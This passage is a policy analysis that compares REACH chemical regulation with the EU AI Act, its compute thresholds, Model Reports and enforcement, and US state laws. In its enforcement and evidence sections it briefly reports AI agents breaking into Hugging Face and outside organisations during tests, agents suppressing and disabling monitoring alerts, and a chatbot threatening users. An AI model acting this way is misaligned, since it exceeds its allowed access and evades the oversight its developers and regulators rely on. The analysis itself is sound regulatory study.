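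The Commission published the details in a voluntary code in July 2025. A provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, according to the copy of the law in *General-purpose AI models*. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, a Model Report on each model. The report describes the model, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators.

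The developer must submit the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version without delay. A model can therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the complete evidence, and the developer doesn't need the office's approval after submitting it either.

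Signatories have to update the report when something seriously undermines their case that the risk is acceptable. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, a serious incident and better evaluation methods. If a signatory deliberately changes the model, it must complete the update before offering the changed version to customers. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, a regular deadline that REACH does not have. The signatory can skip this six-monthly update if the model's abilities and the ways it can be used have not changed, or if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month.

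### Evidence about a similar model

The Code also has a counterpart to read-across. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. It makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify on chemical weapons but not on cyberattacks. Three conditions apply:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
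- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluation, according to the encyclopedia article *General-purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its developer may also skip the six-monthly update if the model qualifies for every identified risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that such models can be exempt from the commitment to publish summaries.

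This saves work for a company that releases a slightly improved model every few months. It also requires more than the weak read-across for the floor polish ester, because the developer has to run some tests on the new model. But quick benchmarks can miss a difference that matters. If both models score close to the maximum, the benchmark can't show that the new one is more capable. The developer also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, although the AI Office can question that judgment later.

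### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline (European Commission's *Article 91*). If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it (European Commission's *Article 93*).

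Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a provider also risks a fine if it refuses to supply information. These powers go further than ECHA's.

The AI Office sent its first information requests in the last week of August, in two groups (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The first group went to leading developers and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. By early November, all the leading companies had replied and the office was analysing their answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI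 e da Anthropic*.

Several incidents had made the matter urgent. During tests in July, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built on models from the American developer OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models from Anthropic, another American developer, had entered three outside organisations. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about the number of incidents, the models involved and the effects in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She also said that companies did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

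*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which supports the Commission's position. But the duties fall on providers, and a developer normally becomes one by placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to internal uses that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. A security test of an unreleased model may not meet either condition.

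The Commission also depends on developers for access. In May it still could not examine the most advanced models directly, though OpenAI had offered access to one, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Stan reports that Anthropic agreed in June to share its model Mythos. By September the Commission was building its own secure test environments (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)), and the AI Office was hiring 38 more people (KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

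In late November, the Commission's publicly known steps against the leading developers were still information requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups urged EU leaders to use the remaining powers, up to removal from the market. The groups objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' compute use and evaluation results. Four months is too short to judge enforcement, especially since the Commission must normally gather information before it can justify stronger action.

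### State laws in the United States

A law can require a developer to publish evidence, submit it to an authority, have an outsider audit it, or obtain permission before release. The EU system relies mainly on submission, with some external evaluation under the Code.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. Developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, by the time they deploy a new model, a report summarising their risk assessments. They also send a state office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law does not require an audit, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

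New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a serious safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either towards independent audits. None of the three states requires developers to get an authority's permission before releasing a model, so a developer there can publish an unconvincing report and deploy the model the same day.

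### Tonnage and compute compared

Both triggers are easy to measure, and neither requires test results. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as an objective measure that lets authorities act early. Another advantage is that few companies can afford the largest training runs, and each carries out only one or two a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Smaller developers therefore avoid the burden.

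| | Tonnage under REACH | Training compute under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it stands in for | Exposure | Capability |
| Steps | Four, at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year | One for capability evidence, at 10^25 FLOP |
| What counts | One registrant's yearly volume of a substance | All the computation used to train a model |
| Who can check it | Inspectors, from production and import records | The AI Office, mostly from the developer's own records |
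| Whether the company can contest it | No, but it can justify omitting individual studies | Yes, by showing that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk |

The first row matters most. Unlike tonnage, training compute gives a rough idea of what a product can do, but not of how many people will use it or for what. The developers of two models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP have the same duties even if one model has a thousand users and the other a hundred million. The Commission can consider the number of users when it designates a smaller model, but it then has to justify the designation itself.

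The single step also creates a sharper divide than the REACH bands. A chemical company that grows from 5 to 50 tonnes adds a few studies at a time. A developer at 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to provide any capability evidence, while one at 1.1 × 10^25 must provide the full set. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that the state's governor convened, notes that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set discrete boundaries. The most ambitious developers have little reason to stay below the line, since more compute generally gives them a better model. A smaller company whose planned model would only just exceed the line is probably more tempted to stay below it.

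### What algorithmic progress does to the threshold

A tonne of solvent used in the same way exposes people about as much today as it did in 2007, but a unit of compute produces more capability each year because developers find more efficient training methods. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a capability that first took *C* FLOP takes *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could reproduce a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP, the amount that triggers the EU's duties, with about a ninth of that compute (1.1 × 10^24 FLOP) two years later.

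The true rate is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. The table applies both ends of this range, and an illustrative tenfold rate, to a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10^23 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
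| 10 times | 10^24 | 10^23 | 2 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1.1 years |

After two years, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 400. At the lower rate, revising the threshold every year or two might be enough. At the higher rate, a model with the same capability would by then need less compute than even the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. Progress may also be faster for some capabilities than for others, so regulators can't use one average to tell when a particular dangerous capability will take little compute to reproduce.

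Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect such progress, and the Commission is reviewing it. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the aim. If the danger lies in an absolute level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The Act, however, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under that definition the threshold could rise, because the leading developers keep using more compute. An older capability could then fall outside the rules while remaining just as dangerous, unless defences against it had improved.

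### Capability gained outside the main training run

Developers can also increase a model's abilities without a second large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three ways to do this:

- They can spend more computation on inference, the stage at which a finished model produces answers, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best.
- They can use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one and reaches comparable abilities with much less compute.
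- They can fine-tune a finished model on new data, typically with less than 1% of the computation of its original training.

A company that fine-tunes another developer's model rarely becomes its provider. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, it does so only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference. The EU's Code partly fills this gap, since an increase in inference compute can be a reason to update a Model Report, but only for models already above the threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP stays outside the rules however much computation its users devote to each answer, unless its provider or the Commission finds that it has high-impact capabilities.

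### Replacing or supplementing compute

These weaknesses have led some researchers to question fixed compute thresholds altogether. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The obvious replacement is to base duties on what a model can do. This would catch an efficient small model and spare a large but harmless one. But someone would have to test every model first, and a developer who knew that a high score brought more duties might choose easy tests or put little effort into eliciting the model's best performance.

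Users would be easier to count, and their number would reflect exposure, which compute leaves out. But a threshold based on users would apply too late to a model that is dangerous in the hands of a few people or causes harm during testing. Revenue has a similar weakness. SB 53 uses it alongside compute to limit the heaviest duties to large companies, so a small developer with a very capable model has fewer obligations.

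The case for supplementing compute thresholds is stronger than the case for replacing them. *Beyond Training* describes compute as a useful pre-screen for potentially capable models, but one that cannot govern what happens after training. Lawmakers could add a lower threshold, for example at 10^24 FLOP, at which developers would run a short set of prescribed tests, and only worrying results would trigger the full evaluation. REACH already works this way when a positive test for mutations in bacteria leads to studies from a higher tonnage band.

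A lower step would cover more developers, some of them small, and give the AI Office more results to examine. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a lower step would delay the problem by only about two years, because a capability that now takes 10^25 FLOP would by then take little more than 10^24. The Commission would still have to revise both steps regularly, and it would need the power to designate models that fall below them.

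## What REACH's record implies for AI capability evidence

Developers of the largest AI models now report to an EU authority on dangerous capabilities, much as chemical companies report to ECHA on hazards. REACH's compliance record shows several ways such a system can fail, but hardly anyone has used it to judge the rules for AI.

### Who has made the comparison

The most explicit comparison seems to be *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation*, a 2020 blog post by ldodds that describes itself as a thought experiment. Drawing on the design of chemicals law, it suggests that companies should register certain AI systems, such as facial recognition, test them by agreed methods, and share data and costs. It does not discuss how many REACH dossiers turned out to be deficient. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how EU rules affect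 the global AI market, lists REACH among its references.

Other precedents are more popular than REACH. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite many proposals modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale. Lindsey (2026) draws lessons from the American Meat Inspection Act and from the Red Flag Acts, early motor vehicle laws that Lindsey treats as having caused unintended harm. The five lessons below are inferences from REACH's record, not findings from the AI literature.

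### A filed report can still be inadequate

REACH dossiers regularly passed the completeness check and later failed a compliance check. An AI authority can likewise tell at once whether a developer has filed a report, but not whether the tests in it would have detected a dangerous capability.

A dispute in California concerns an even simpler gap. The state's SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework, then requires it to follow that framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to assign every new model a risk tier, from one to three, for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, and published a safety report, known as a system card, for each. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated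 California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, none of the three system cards contained any tiers. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

This is one group's allegation against one company, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. The Midas Project only compared OpenAI's reports with the company's promises, which is closer to a completeness check than to an assessment of the tests.

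If developers write their own requirements, they can make compliance easier by promising fewer assessments. REACH avoids this problem because chemical companies can't shorten Annex IX.

Outsiders can seldom judge the quality of the tests, because developers choose what to disclose. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on its causes. Carpenter and Ezell say that developers' documentation is inconsistent and incomplete, and that developers may not record some internal tests in detail.

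### Substitutes for a full evaluation

For high-volume chemicals, companies relied on adaptations, which usually cost less, more often than on experimental studies.

Developers have a similar incentive under the EU's Code of Practice, which exempts a model from independent external evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. If a company releases a slightly better model every few months, most of its models could rely on an older model's full evaluation. The AI Office could monitor this by publishing the share of reports that use the exemption, as ECHA does for read-across.

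OpenAI's system cards contain another kind of substitute. For GPT-5.6 and Astra, the company reported results under its older internal Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. It told Fortune that this remains the foundation of its safety work, and that the May framework explains how its practices meet legal requirements. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control. If that is right, OpenAI acted like a chemical company that submits a thorough study of liver damage to meet a requirement that also covers harm to the unborn.

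### Models that stay in use

Like a chemical company, an AI developer can start selling its product in the EU before an authority has read the evidence.

Most AI models are easier to withdraw than chemicals, however. A developer can switch off a hosted model, one that runs on its own servers, for every customer, whereas a floor polish ingredient is already in people's homes. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available model Fable and the restricted version of Mythos. The risk from late checks is therefore smaller for hosted models. It is greater for models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

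The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of two models, one of them unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so even a check before sale would have come too late to prevent it. Two years earlier, Carpenter and Ezell pointed out that a failed drug mostly sits harmlessly on a shelf, while others may steal or copy an unreleased model. They ask whether developers should also need approval for some development work, such as a large training run. REACH offers little guidance on this, because most laboratory research falls below its one-tonne threshold.

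### Sanctions and the incentive to delay

Because ECHA can't revoke a registration over missing data, some chemical companies benefit from delay. The Commission can order an AI model off the market, but this power deters only developers who expect the Commission to use it. ECO reports that Commissioner Virkkunen told journalists in November that the first steps are always requests for information and that investigations are also possible.

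American law gives developers more room to delay. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it without a data breach or other specific trigger, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for a large developer. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the law's threshold, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

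California's attorney general has turned to more general laws. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public (California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

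*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the attorney general wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Taking those profits would directly reduce the incentive to delay. The attorney general also says in the complaint that the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. EU officials had the same difficulty with chemicals before 2007.

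### Evidence that goes out of date

Chemical companies seldom update their dossiers unprompted, but a substance does not change, so a good rat study from 2010 remains valid. Evidence about AI goes out of date much faster. Carpenter and Ezell note that fine-tuning changes what a model does, and so does "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in steps. A customer who adds new tools can therefore make the developer's test results obsolete without altering the model.

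Even the six-monthly updates under the Code may be too infrequent. According to the California complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later the company published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Any report from the summer that relied on monitoring as a safeguard would already need revision. Uuk says the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that are harder to monitor, and about how the companies have changed their risk assessments since the incidents.

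The Code's duty to update a report early in such cases may not be enough, because chemical companies often neglected a similar duty until ECHA wrote to them.

### Where AI differs from chemicals

ECHA receives far too many dossiers to check them all. An AI authority could examine every report if fifteen developers each filed four a year, since the total of 60 would be less than a third of the number of substances ECHA checked in 2025. But an AI report may take longer to assess than a chemical dossier, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that the number of developers could grow if training becomes cheaper.

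The AI authority's task is harder because AI lacks standard tests. REACH prescribes the studies and requires laboratories to run toxicity tests under "good laboratory practice", a set of rules on record-keeping and inspection. Drug regulators also know most of the harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell explain that these regulators can define liver damage, measure it and estimate how often it occurs. AI, however, may cause harms that nobody has yet imagined.

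Adversarial testing finds only the failures that testers think to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to bank stress tests that, before the 2008 financial crisis, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Automated tests can measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general ability. Models may also behave better in a test than in real use.

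An AI authority would therefore have to develop its standards while applying them. It could start with detailed guidance on each type of test, which it can revise within months, and wait to write fixed lists like REACH's annexes until the test methods have settled.

### One submission under two systems

Suppose a developer tests a new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and reports that the risk is acceptable. The model solved two of 20 hacking exercises, with no software tools and one attempt at each. With tools and ten attempts at each, it would have solved 12. The test resembles the rabbit study of the organic peroxide, in which the dose was too low for a negative result to mean much.

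The table compares a process like REACH's with one in which an authority must approve the report before release. The REACH times are for a simple case, on the generous assumption that the authority selects this report and starts its check at once. The times for the approval process are invented, as is the time for a new test (two months in one case and three weeks in the other).

| Step | Process like REACH's | Review before release |
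|---|---|---|
| Authority confirms that the report is complete | Week 3 | Week 3 |
| Model goes on sale | Week 3 | Week 12, with new safeguards |
| Authority orders a test with tools and repeated attempts | Months 17–23 | Week 5 |
| Authority learns that the model solves 12 exercises | Months 19–25 | Week 8 |
| Time on sale before anyone knows | About 18 to 24 months | None |

Under the REACH-like process, a developer that releases a new model every six months would have put out three or four successors by the time the result arrived. Each successor's report might cite the first model as its safe reference.

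The reviewers find the danger before release, but only because they know to ask about tools. Less experienced reviewers might accept the original test, and the model would then go on sale with official approval. If the model had again solved only two exercises in the new test, the review would have delayed a harmless model by about five weeks.

Much of the difference comes from how quickly the authority checks the reports, not from whether it checks them before release. If it let the developer release the model at once but read every report within five weeks, it would have the result in week 8, after the model had been on sale for two months instead of two years. That may be acceptable if the developer can switch the model off, but not if anyone can download its weights.

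### The case for submission and review

Supporters of reporting duties can argue that lawmakers don't need to agree on how dangerous AI is before they ask for evidence. Casper and colleagues want the first rules to produce information, because waiting for proof of harm before requiring transparency makes that proof harder to get. The Commission made the same argument about untested chemicals in 2001.

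A duty to report should also be acceptable to many who are sceptical of AI regulation. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 article by 17 researchers who want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. A reporting duty commits lawmakers to little compared with a licence or a ban.

The AI Act seems to have done little so far to delay or prevent model releases in the EU. GovAI's researchers found that 11% of 375 language models reached the EU late or never, compared with 7% in the UK. They attributed most of the regulatory delays to data protection law and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any (Figueiredo 2026). But they published before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and they cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later.

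### The case for prior approval

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required tests combined with a veto. The authority uses the test results to decide whether the company may take its next step, such as selling the product. This gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would, because the authority's standard is usually higher than their own. A company with new products in development also wants to keep the authority's trust. ECHA has much less of this influence because it registers any complete dossier.

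The argument is strongest for irreversible harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to act against the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing preventive measures when delay could have irreversible consequences. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) asks regulators to presume that a system breaks the law until its developer proves otherwise, because civil society often lacks the money, time, expertise and data to prove a breach.

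Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI is ready for such a system. A drug is an identifiable molecule, but it is unclear when a modified model counts as a new product. An authority may not see every test, or the tests it sees may all miss the danger. Developers might also train models in secret or abroad, although large training runs use so much computing power that data centre operators could notice them. Carpenter and Ezell do not think these problems are insoluble, but they recommend experimenting with other rules and better tests first.

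The FDA's record also shows that a regulator's veto is much weaker once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, for which companies made 85 commitments to do further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 (31%) and submitted another eight for review. AI models change after release far more than drugs do, so an AI authority would depend even more on follow-up studies.

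### Independent and government testers

A developer that writes its own report decides what to include, whether or not an authority must approve the report. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These evaluators could see failed tests and near misses that never appear in a report. They could also be present during development, when the Hugging Face attack took place.

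Banking is a precedent on a much larger scale. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell. Regulators see hundreds of indicators on each bank every quarter.

But the pledges are voluntary, and a company could restrict what its evaluators see or publish. REACH's record suggests that an independent tester isn't enough. Commercial laboratories carry out studies for registrants, but the registrant chooses the laboratory and summarises the results for ECHA. Embedded evaluators would be a stronger check if they could report directly to an authority.

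Developers do not pay government testers, but the testers need access and expertise. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could tell the office about tests that a developer left out.

### Regulating conduct, uses or liability

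*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. The Hugging Face attack supports this view, because duties on the company would apply to its security and internal tests whether or not it ever sold the model. An authority also wouldn't have to decide which modified version counts as a new product. But such a law would not cover a dangerous model from a small developer.

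Regulating how AI is used instead would be similar to considering exposure in chemicals law. A model that is harmless when used for translation may be dangerous when it controls a power station, and rules for power stations could address that danger without adding requirements for translation. Rules for specific uses work less well when AI agents do things nobody asked them to do.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes liability as an alternative. Under this proposal, the law would focus on inputs, especially data, rather than try to trace every possible harmful output back to its cause. Liability would depend on how often a system is used and where the harm originates.

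Liability did little to control chemicals because victims could rarely prove what had made them ill. It may work better for some harms from AI, such as cyberattacks, which can come to light within days and leave records that point to the company responsible. It would still not help after a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

Lawmakers can combine these approaches. Carpenter and Ezell note that approval coexists with liability and other rules in many industries. A reporting duty could strengthen liability, because a court could compare what a developer knew from its tests with what it told the public.
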